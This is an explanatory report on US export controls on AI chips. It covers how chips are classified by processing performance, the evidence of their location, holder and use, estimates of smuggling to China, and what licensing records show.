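# US Export Controls on AI Chips and the Evidence of Where Chips Are and How They Are Used

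## What the controls restrict and which facts compliance depends on

US export controls on AI chips limit which advanced processors companies may send abroad, to which countries and customers, and for what purposes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods that have both civilian and military uses. Some sales require a licence, which is BIS's permission to export specific goods to a specific recipient, often with conditions. BIS first applied such controls to AI chips in October 2022, with China as the main target, and has rewritten them several times since.

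The controls concern AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), they suit AI better than traditional computer processors because they perform an enormous number of calculations at once. Only a few companies can manufacture them. The best known come from the Californian company Nvidia, whose H100 is the standard example below. Buyers usually receive the chips already mounted in servers and run hundreds or thousands of them in data centres.

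An H100 is the same chip in a hospital's research cluster as in a weapons laboratory, so the controls allow it for some holders, places and purposes and forbid it for others. Checking whether a particular chip is lawful therefore requires information about its holder, location and use that cannot be obtained from the chip itself.

### Why the United States restricts the chips

The military argument came first. In the rule that began the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency pointed to the vast resources China was putting into defence modernisation and to its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which enlists civilian companies and laboratories in military development. A year later the agency spelled out the steps of its reasoning in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*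 (2023). Advanced chips supply the computing power for supercomputers and AI models. These in turn help engineers to design and use weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. China's government, the agency wrote, wants the chips in order to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest rule, adds cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to the feared uses. (It also writes "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order.)

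The other aim is to slow Chinese AI in general. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the trend since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models, civilian as well as military. This greatly changes the evidence an exporter needs. If military use were the only concern, a Chinese online retailer could clear itself by proving that its business is civilian. Where the pace of Chinese AI is also a concern, the retailer's nationality counts against it even with that proof.

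People have disputed from the start whether the controls serve these aims. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and meant to keep the controls as focused as it could. By January 2026 the agency was citing American leadership in AI as a reason to permit some sales, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to export certain chips to China under licence. The two aims have changed little, but the rules on which sales are permitted have changed, sometimes within months.

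### Why US law follows the goods abroad

A control that ended at the US border would be easy to evade, because a buyer in a permitted country could take delivery and ship the chips elsewhere the next day. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress therefore authorised BIS to regulate exports and also two kinds of event that happen entirely outside the United States.

For physical goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as an actual shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. The second definition doesn't require a shipment, so a server can undergo an in-country transfer without being moved.

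The regulations bind foreign people and companies as well as American ones. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase for this principle, "the law follows the goods". According to their paper *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a foreign reseller who passes chips to a forbidden buyer is liable under the EAR. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, but a criminal case needs an indictment from the Department of Justice and then an arrest, which may depend on another country's willingness to extradite.

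A chip can be subject to the controls even if it was never in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. The foreign direct product rule brings foreign-made goods under the EAR when they are the product of specified US technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing items when it rewrote the controls in November 2026.

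These rules give BIS legal authority over a chip in a warehouse in Johor, but not the means to check that the chip is there. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, since it would require access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad.

### The four facts

Under the regulations, whether an export, re-export or transfer is lawful depends on four facts: the item, its destination, who will have it (the end user), and what they will do with it (the end use).

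The end user is the person who finally receives and uses the goods. A forwarding agent or other intermediary does not count, according to a glossary published by the University of Arkansas at Little Rock. The glossary defines end use as a description of how the final recipient intends to use the goods, so the exporter has to judge at the time of sale how the recipient will use them.

A good answer on one of the four facts does not remove the need to check the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters in its general guidance that a sale may need a licence because of its end user or end use even when its destination does not require one. A chip is diverted if its location, holder or use changes to one that the rules or the licence do not allow.

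### The item: how a chip gets its classification

BIS classifies controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number. The two most relevant here are 3A090, which covers the chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain them. Further codes ending in ".z" cover other products that contain a 3A090 chip, so that sellers cannot avoid the control by selling the chip as part of something else.

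A chip falls under 3A090 mainly because of its *total processing performance*, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist mostly of these operations. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Data sheet figures usually include this doubling already, so the calculation is usually just the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input.

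Multiplying by the bit length makes scores comparable across different kinds of arithmetic. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so a maker could otherwise raise or lower the score by choosing which speed to report. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does a chip that performs 300 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

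The figure of 4,800 is the main threshold. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

That is more than three times the threshold. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule, manages about 148 trillion:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

This is roughly half the threshold. The H100's data sheet also lists a speed about twice as high, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in suitably arranged data ("sparsity"). BIS counts only the speed for ordinary, dense data.

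A second measure, *performance density*, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. It is used to cover small chips that have a high TPP for their size, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers to match a big one. The stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. 3A090.b covers chips below those thresholds that have either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

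Nvidia plainly chose the H20's unusual specifications to stay below these lower limits. If the chip's silicon has the same area as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in one branch of 3A090.b. It misses the other branch because its score of 2,370 is just over one per cent below the 2,400 threshold. In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia that the H20 would still need a licence for China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern about end use.

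BIS excludes from 3A090 any chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, if its TPP is below 4,800. A chip outside 3A090 may still be subject to lighter controls. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists one such entry, 3A991.p, which then began at only 8 trillion operations per second.

Of the four facts, the item is by far the easiest to establish. A chip's speed and silicon area are fixed when it leaves the factory, and BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its published material, so an outsider can often work out the classification from a data sheet. The classification can still be in doubt before the sale. A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know what it is making, and under BIS's 2025 text it had to presume that an advanced logic chip belonged in 3A090.a unless an approved or authorised designer attested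 otherwise or the finished chip had few enough transistors (in the basic case, under 30 billion). For the chips that BIS opened to China in January 2026, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. An H100 that scored 15,800 in the laboratory will score the same in Penang three years later, so a test of this kind needs doing only once.

### The destination, the end user and the end use

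The other three facts can change. Suppose a seller has an order for 1,000 H100s, mounted in servers, for a data centre in Malaysia, under the rules in force since 19 November 2026. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on who the buyer is, even if the chips, the ship and the street address are the same. If the buyer is a US company, the seller needs no licence on account of the destination, provided it files certain reports. If the buyer is a Malaysian company, the seller needs a licence. If the buyer is the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, the seller needs a licence and BIS applies a presumption of denial.

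Suppose the US company lawfully takes delivery and, some months later, rents 800 of the chips over the network to a firm in Shanghai that wants to train a language model. The chips have not moved and their holder has not changed. According to Morrison Foerster, the new control covers such remote access for a Chinese company once the chips' combined TPP reaches 12 million, and 800 H100s have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. The data centre's operator therefore needs a licence for a use that began after the chips were exported. The control applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, even a later owner who took no part in the original sale.

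The rules also depend on the buyer's *ultimate parent company*, the one at the top of its chain of ownership. A purchase of shares in another country can give the holder of the chips a new ultimate parent without anyone in the data centre noticing.

None of these events changes the chip. Its serial number identifies it but doesn't record where it has been, who owns it or who is renting it. An engineer examining an H100 could establish that it falls under 3A090.a, but not whether its last owner had broken the law.

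The three changeable facts also call for different kinds of evidence. In principle, someone can check a chip's location by going to look. Evidence of the end user's identity is in contracts, company registers and share ledgers, some of them secret and some of them false. The end use happens only while the software is running, and afterwards the only evidence may be logs that the operator chose to keep. Avellar and Grunewald therefore list separate verification techniques for location, end user and end use. Even perfect proof of location would not establish the other two facts. For example, the 800 rented chips in Malaysia would pass every location check, whoever was using them and for whatever purpose.

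### How the rules came to demand more facts

In October 2022 an exporter had to know comparatively few facts: the chip's performance, whether the chip was going to China, and whether it was meant for a supercomputer there.

The October 2023 rule made compliance depend on the buyer's ownership as well. From 17 November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, needed a licence to receive the chips wherever it was located. BIS also extended the destination controls to many more countries and gave exporters five new red flags, signs of possible diversion that oblige a seller to inquire before going ahead.

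In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule. It would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the most advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and it added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters were left unsure which controls remained, because the rule had absorbed the 2023 provision on Chinese-owned buyers abroad. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the provision had been in force all along. Quartz (2026) reported that the question at issue was whether Chinese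 AI companies had been able to get high-end processors through their operations in countries like Malaysia.

The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy but required applicants to vouch for more facts. It let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with a TPP below 21,000. (The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and has more memory.) Applicants had to vouch for facts that had not been considered before, including the supply of the chip to American customers and the names of remote users in China and seven other places. BIS would review case by case an application to ship an H200 from the United States to a customer in China, but it still presumed refusal if the same chip was to reach that customer by re-export from a third country, or if it was to go to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

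The November 2026 rule formally removed the diffusion rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw an unusually high risk of diversion. The more novel part of the rule was its control on remote access, meaning the use of a chip's computing power over a network by someone who never holds the chip. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the purpose was to prevent companies from getting round the shipment limits by renting computing power in third countries. The control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A data centre with a large Chinese customer may therefore have to know which kind of model that customer is running to tell whether it needs a licence.

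## How many chips have been diverted and how anyone knows

No public register shows where AI chips are after their sale. To estimate how many have reached China illegally, researchers start with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how much more smuggling there is. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. It puts the amount smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured here in 8-bit operations per second.

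### Nvidia's change of position

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, long denied that there was any diversion to estimate. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May 2025. According to *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025), he gave two reasons: Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack, and buyers knew the rules and wanted to keep buying, so they monitored themselves.

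Neither reason was strong even then. Smugglers can send a two-ton rack as freight. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), collects press reports of sellers who relabelled their shipments as tea or toys. It also mentions that Singapore had arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, a case that was public before Huang spoke.

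On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that he blamed a supply chain with many tiers. Huang denied having lied earlier. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) recounted the defence that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them. That could be true no matter how many chips its customers diverted.

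### The known cases

Epoch AI divides its evidence into two classes. *Diversion evidence* covers chips leaving the lawful supply chain outside China, and comes mainly from indictments and press investigations. *Resale evidence* covers the number of vendors inside China, where selling these chips is not a crime, and how much each one sells. Epoch AI reasons that every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, counting the handover from a Chinese company's own shell company to its parent as a resale. Each class of evidence can therefore produce its own estimate of the total number of smuggled chips, and the two estimates should roughly agree.

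The diversion list has twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s, an older Nvidia chip, equal to about two H100s in total. The largest is the US case against employees of the server maker Super Micro, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The second largest involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appeared to hold 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. These two cases, both unproven, account for nearly nine tenths of the list's total of about 282,000.

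### From known cases to a total

To get from this list to a total, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range that the researchers consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results becomes the range of the estimate. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
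| Accuracy of the reported diversion | 80% | 61–94% |
| Share of diversion that anyone has detected | about 25% | 10–80% |
| Vendors in China, 2024 | not given | 38–150 |
| Vendors in China, 2025 | not given | 20–200 |
| Chips sold per vendor per year | not given | 204–12,000 |
| Share of smuggled chips that pass through such vendors | 82% | 57–96% |

To estimate diversion, the simulation first picks how much of the hardware in each alleged case really reached China. For Super Micro, it picks between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion in servers. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million in servers to China, but it also alleges that most of the servers went there. For Megaspeed, the simulation picks anything from no chips to all 50,000. It then applies a further discount for inaccurate reports and divides by the detection rate.

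The last step matters most. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases did reach China. If investigators detect a quarter of all diversion, the true total is 520,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.3 million, and if they detect 80 per cent, it is only about 160,000. Epoch AI took its middle value partly from research on other offences, which suggests detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion also involves financial fraud. It also expects investigators to detect more of it than of some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender brings earlier shipments to light. Both points are sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. (Epoch AI isn't even consistent about its own range, which a note gives as 10 to 60 per cent.)

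The resale-side estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the volume each one sells, then raises the result to account for chips that bypass the vendors. The vendor counts come from 2024 newspaper reporting. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Volumes are harder to estimate because one vendor might sell a few dozen chips a month and another might fill an order for 2,000.

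The diversion side gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale side gives about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the two, giving more weight to diversion, and gets a median of 660,000. This is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting because both sides occasionally produce very high totals, and averaging a very high total with an ordinary one still gives a high result.

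Averaging also narrows the range. This would be fully justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence.

A total of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The low end of the range would be about a fifth, and the high end more than half.

### What the known cases can support

Prosecutors and reporters don't find cases at random. One broker's $120 million order was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. If big schemes attract attention, investigators may already have found well over a quarter of the smuggled volume, in which case Epoch AI's total is too high. But reporters mostly find vendors who advertise, and a company buying chips for its own use has no reason to advertise. If such purchases make up much of the trade, the total is too low. The evidence doesn't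 show which error is larger.

Because there are so few large cases, a single new one can change the estimate substantially. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, used a similar simulation and got a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The median rose to 312,000 after the Super Micro news.

Later news could lower or raise the count of diverted chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, though it has not said how many it found in the further warehouses it visited. If Nvidia is right, more than a third of the chips on the diversion list would come off it. But two people told The Information, a technology news site, of shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, which is more than the entire list contains. Grunewald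 notes that nobody knows how many of these were Megaspeed's.

Sources disagree on whether the known cases set a minimum for the true total. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says they do in an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. C4ADS (2026), a group that traces shipments through public records, thinks its own findings almost certainly understate the volume. Epoch AI calls its list neither a floor nor a ceiling, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It is still almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, but its diversion model supports less confidence, with a one-in-twenty chance that the total is below 180,000.

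Some reports may also describe the same chips. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China in about three months of 2025, and it repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers. The servers that the indictment traces to China arrived in April and May of that year, so adding the two figures could count the same servers twice. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging its two sides, but a broker's sale on the diversion list could still be part of a larger scheme that is listed separately.

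Customs data can provide evidence of diversion even when no smuggler is caught. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range for a single route. But two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods traveling through a third port, and the server totals don't show which chips the servers contain.

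### Records that would narrow the range

The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, mainly because the detection rate is a guess. More prosecutions would add known cases without showing what share of all diversion those cases represent.

Inspecting a random sample of exported chips would show roughly what share is missing. If inspectors picked 1,000 chips by serial number and couldn't account for 50, they could estimate that 5 per cent of exported chips were missing, give or take about 1.5 percentage points, without guessing a detection rate. Some of the missing chips might be in a warehouse rather than in China, but the remaining uncertainty would be far smaller than it is now.

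To draw such a sample, inspectors would need to know which chips exist and who is supposed to have them. CNAS proposed that BIS require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or passed to a new owner, and require owners abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. With either measure, BIS could see from its records when a chip was unaccounted for.

### Earlier estimates

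CNAS first tried to estimate the scale of chip smuggling in October 2023, when little of it had come to light. Its forecast was deliberately broad, and at the upper end smugglers might take about 4 per cent of the world's AI chip output to China in 2025 (CNAS, 2023).

The best-known earlier figure, about 140,000 chips for 2024, comes from a 2025 CNAS report. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers, and re-export some of the chips. The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called these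 data patchy and probably unreliable.

The CNAS figure of 140,000 can't be compared directly with the figure of 660,000, because the first counts chips smuggled in one year and the second measures computing power smuggled over two, in H100-equivalents. A hundred A100s have about as much computing power as 32 H100s, while a hundred B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, have about as much as 250. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, not far above the CNAS figure. For 2025 it is 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips smuggled by then were newer models. So the number of chips rose by about two thirds in a year, while their total computing power tripled.

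ChinaTalk's total through 2025 is 452,000 H100-equivalents, which is well within Epoch AI's range. This agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

### Whether this much diversion matters

Even if all these numbers are right, the controls could still be working. Smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to substantially close the gap with the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3 per cent of the world's stock. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including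 the chips that China makes itself.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their number suggests. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them if it broke down, though engineers outside Nvidia may be able to repair it. Where vendors sell chips a few hundred at a time, someone also has to bring them together to form a training cluster.

The reply is that China's own supply is the better comparison. Extra computing power equal to half of everything else in the country is a large addition, and 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI, one of the leading American AI companies, had at the time. Chinese developers also depend heavily on foreign chips: CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China for which the training hardware was known, and only two had used Chinese chips. (Many of the others may have used Nvidia chips that their developers had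 bought legally.)

How much diversion is tolerable depends on the aim of the controls. They can still work despite losses of this size if the aim is to keep American companies well ahead in total computing power, but not if it is to keep the chips away from Chinese weapons designers, because a weapons laboratory might need only a few thousand.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could remotely use about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Stopping all smuggling would not have affected this remote access. Epoch AI's total excludes it, and most of it was legal until the rules changed in November 2026.

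## What a licence tells the government

BIS's licensing files contain names and quantities, but they don't reliably show which chips were exported or who holds them. BIS never received an application for much of the trade, and the applications it did receive cover proposed sales, which may not have taken place as described.

### From application to licence

A seller first determines whether a sale needs a licence, based on the item, destination, end user and end use. If it does, the seller can look for a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet set terms. If no exception fits, the seller applies for a licence through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. The application names the seller, buyer, intermediaries and end user, and gives the item's classification, quantity, value and intended end use.

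A 1995 executive order entitles the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to review licence applications alongside BIS. They normally have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and disagreements go to committees of more senior officials. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for an applicant to answer questions. The regulations also set the reviewers' starting position for each kind of sale. Under case-by-case review they weigh the application on its merits, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant gives an unusually good reason.

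A licence covers only the transaction described in the application and usually lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale, a limit on who may use the chips or a duty to report deliveries. The applicant's account is useful even where reviewers can't verify it, because lying to BIS is an offence in itself. If an applicant stated that a server would be in Kuala Lumpur and investigators find it in Shenzhen, they can use that statement as evidence against the seller or its customer.

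Licence exceptions give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) less information than licences do. In October 2023 BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for chips just below the main data-centre threshold and some powerful consumer chips. Exporters had to notify BIS 25 days before sending these chips to China, which gave the agency time to demand a full application. Other exceptions require no notice.

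### Licences for 879,868 chips

The government normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Some applications may still have been pending, so the difference between the two figures isn't a count of refusals.

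The approvals also don't show how many chips were delivered. The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia had permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 H200s each, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). Counting the May approvals as deliveries would have overestimated these two companies' new Nvidia chips by 130,000.

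Much of the shortfall came from China's own import licensing. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China was issuing licences case by case, and most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. A company can't install those chips in Malaysia instead, because a US licence for delivery to China doesn't cover that. Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since US export rules count it as part of China. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences.

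The information in a licence file also goes out of date. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), all four Chinese companies that the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. But according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Being on the list doesn't by itself bar a company from buying chips. Still, a reviewer who checked the list on the day of approval could have correctly found that a buyer wasn't on it, and the file would have been misleading a few months later. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence if circumstances change, but only after it learns of the change.

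The files do give the names of intermediaries, which are hard to find elsewhere. The House Foreign Affairs Committee accuses Nvidia of asking to route sales through "possible chip-smuggling fronts". The accusation may be wrong, but the committee could make it only because Nvidia had to name those companies in advance, when reviewers could still object.

### Sales that need no licence

Before November 2026, a Malaysian-owned company could in practice buy thousands of H100s for a data centre in Johor without anyone applying to BIS for a licence. The exporter had to file shipping details electronically if the chips left from the United States, but there was no such US filing if they went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. In that case, BIS had no declared end use to compare with later events and no chance to notice if five apparently unrelated buyers shared an address.

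For a year, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 ownership rule still applied, and even sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad could go ahead without a licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that the rule did apply, but it had no applications to review for sales made without one. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped that year. The new guidance didn't require data centres to stop using those chips.

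### The five-country requirement

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026. (The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is an odd arrangement for a BIS regulation.)

For the Malaysian company in Johor, BIS now learns before shipment who wants the chips, how many, through which intermediaries and for what purpose. Reviewers can then check whether the plan makes sense. Suppose the company asks for 20,000 H100s for a building with a 5-megawatt power supply. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the order would need about 25 megawatts before cooling. Either the company has another site or somebody else is getting most of the chips. Without a licence application, only the seller would be able to ask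 about the mismatch before shipment.

The licence requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them, according to Morrison Foerster. If the company later sells half its servers to another local firm, it needs a new licence. BIS's records therefore stay up to date only if the holder applies. If it sells the servers without applying, the file still lists them under its name. Failing to apply is a violation, which gives prosecutors a simpler case than they had before, but they can't learn from a missing application that the servers have gone.

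Sales to American-owned buyers are exempt from the licence requirement if they are reported. Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report them, and the reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS therefore learns about American companies' purchases without having to approve each one. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to set up an American parent company or pretend to have one.

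Two large gaps remain in the licensing data. First, the new requirement didn't oblige owners to apply for chips that had already arrived, though they now need a licence to pass them on. A separate part of the rule gives data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. Second, sales to most other countries still need no licence on account of the destination, so the sale of H100s to a Japanese company for a data centre in Japan produces no application. The rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. But smugglers can change route as soon as a new requirement appears, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will have little licensing data from the country they move to.

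### Data centres that report their stock

Even a complete set of applications wouldn't show where chips are now. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records from applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, but an inspector needs to know the current stock at a site. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

One existing programme does require them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long been able to approve a foreign company as a *validated end user*, which can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each sale. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in specified countries, but only for trusted end users that meet certain prerequisites. Approval can cover everything on the US control list that a data centre needs, including AI chips, except a class of military items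 known as the "600 series".

In return for quicker deliveries, the operator gives BIS information for as long as the arrangement lasts. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it must keep an inventory log and report every six months. BIS can then check the log against suppliers' records. If those records show 10,000 chips delivered, and the log lists 9,400 in use, 300 in storage and 200 returned for repair, 100 are missing. With an ordinary licence, BIS might have only the number delivered.

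The operator writes the log, though, and could keep listing chips that it has sold. BIS could check the deliveries against suppliers' records, but to check which chips remain at the site, it would have to send someone there or use some technical means of locating them. Chips that disappear the day after a report might not show up as missing for another six months. The log also doesn't record what the chips have computed. It is still the better starting point for the random sample discussed earlier, because it gives inspectors a current list of serial numbers to draw from.

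### The terms for selling H200s to China

The H200 rule of January 2026 also requires more than an ordinary licence application does, but nearly all of it is due before the chips are exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the certifications an applicant must make to have a sale to China considered case by case. The last column of the table below is an assessment of who could check each one.

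| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performs within the stated limits | Exporter, then an independent US laboratory | The laboratory, before shipment |
| Sale won't delay US orders or divert factory capacity | Exporter | BIS, from order books and factory bookings |
| Computing power sent to China is at most half that sold in the US | Exporter | BIS, from sales accounts and export filings |
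| No military or weapons use, and no barred users | Exporter | US intelligence agencies, in some cases |
| Recipient screens its customers | Recipient, through the exporter | BIS can read the procedures; testing them requires the recipient's records |
| Full list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries | Recipient, through the exporter | BIS can screen the names; finding omissions requires access logs |
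| A recipient that rents out computing power won't pass trained model weights to undisclosed users | Recipient, through the exporter | Hardly anyone outside the recipient |
| Recipient's site is physically secure | Exporter, using the recipient's information | An inspector at the site |

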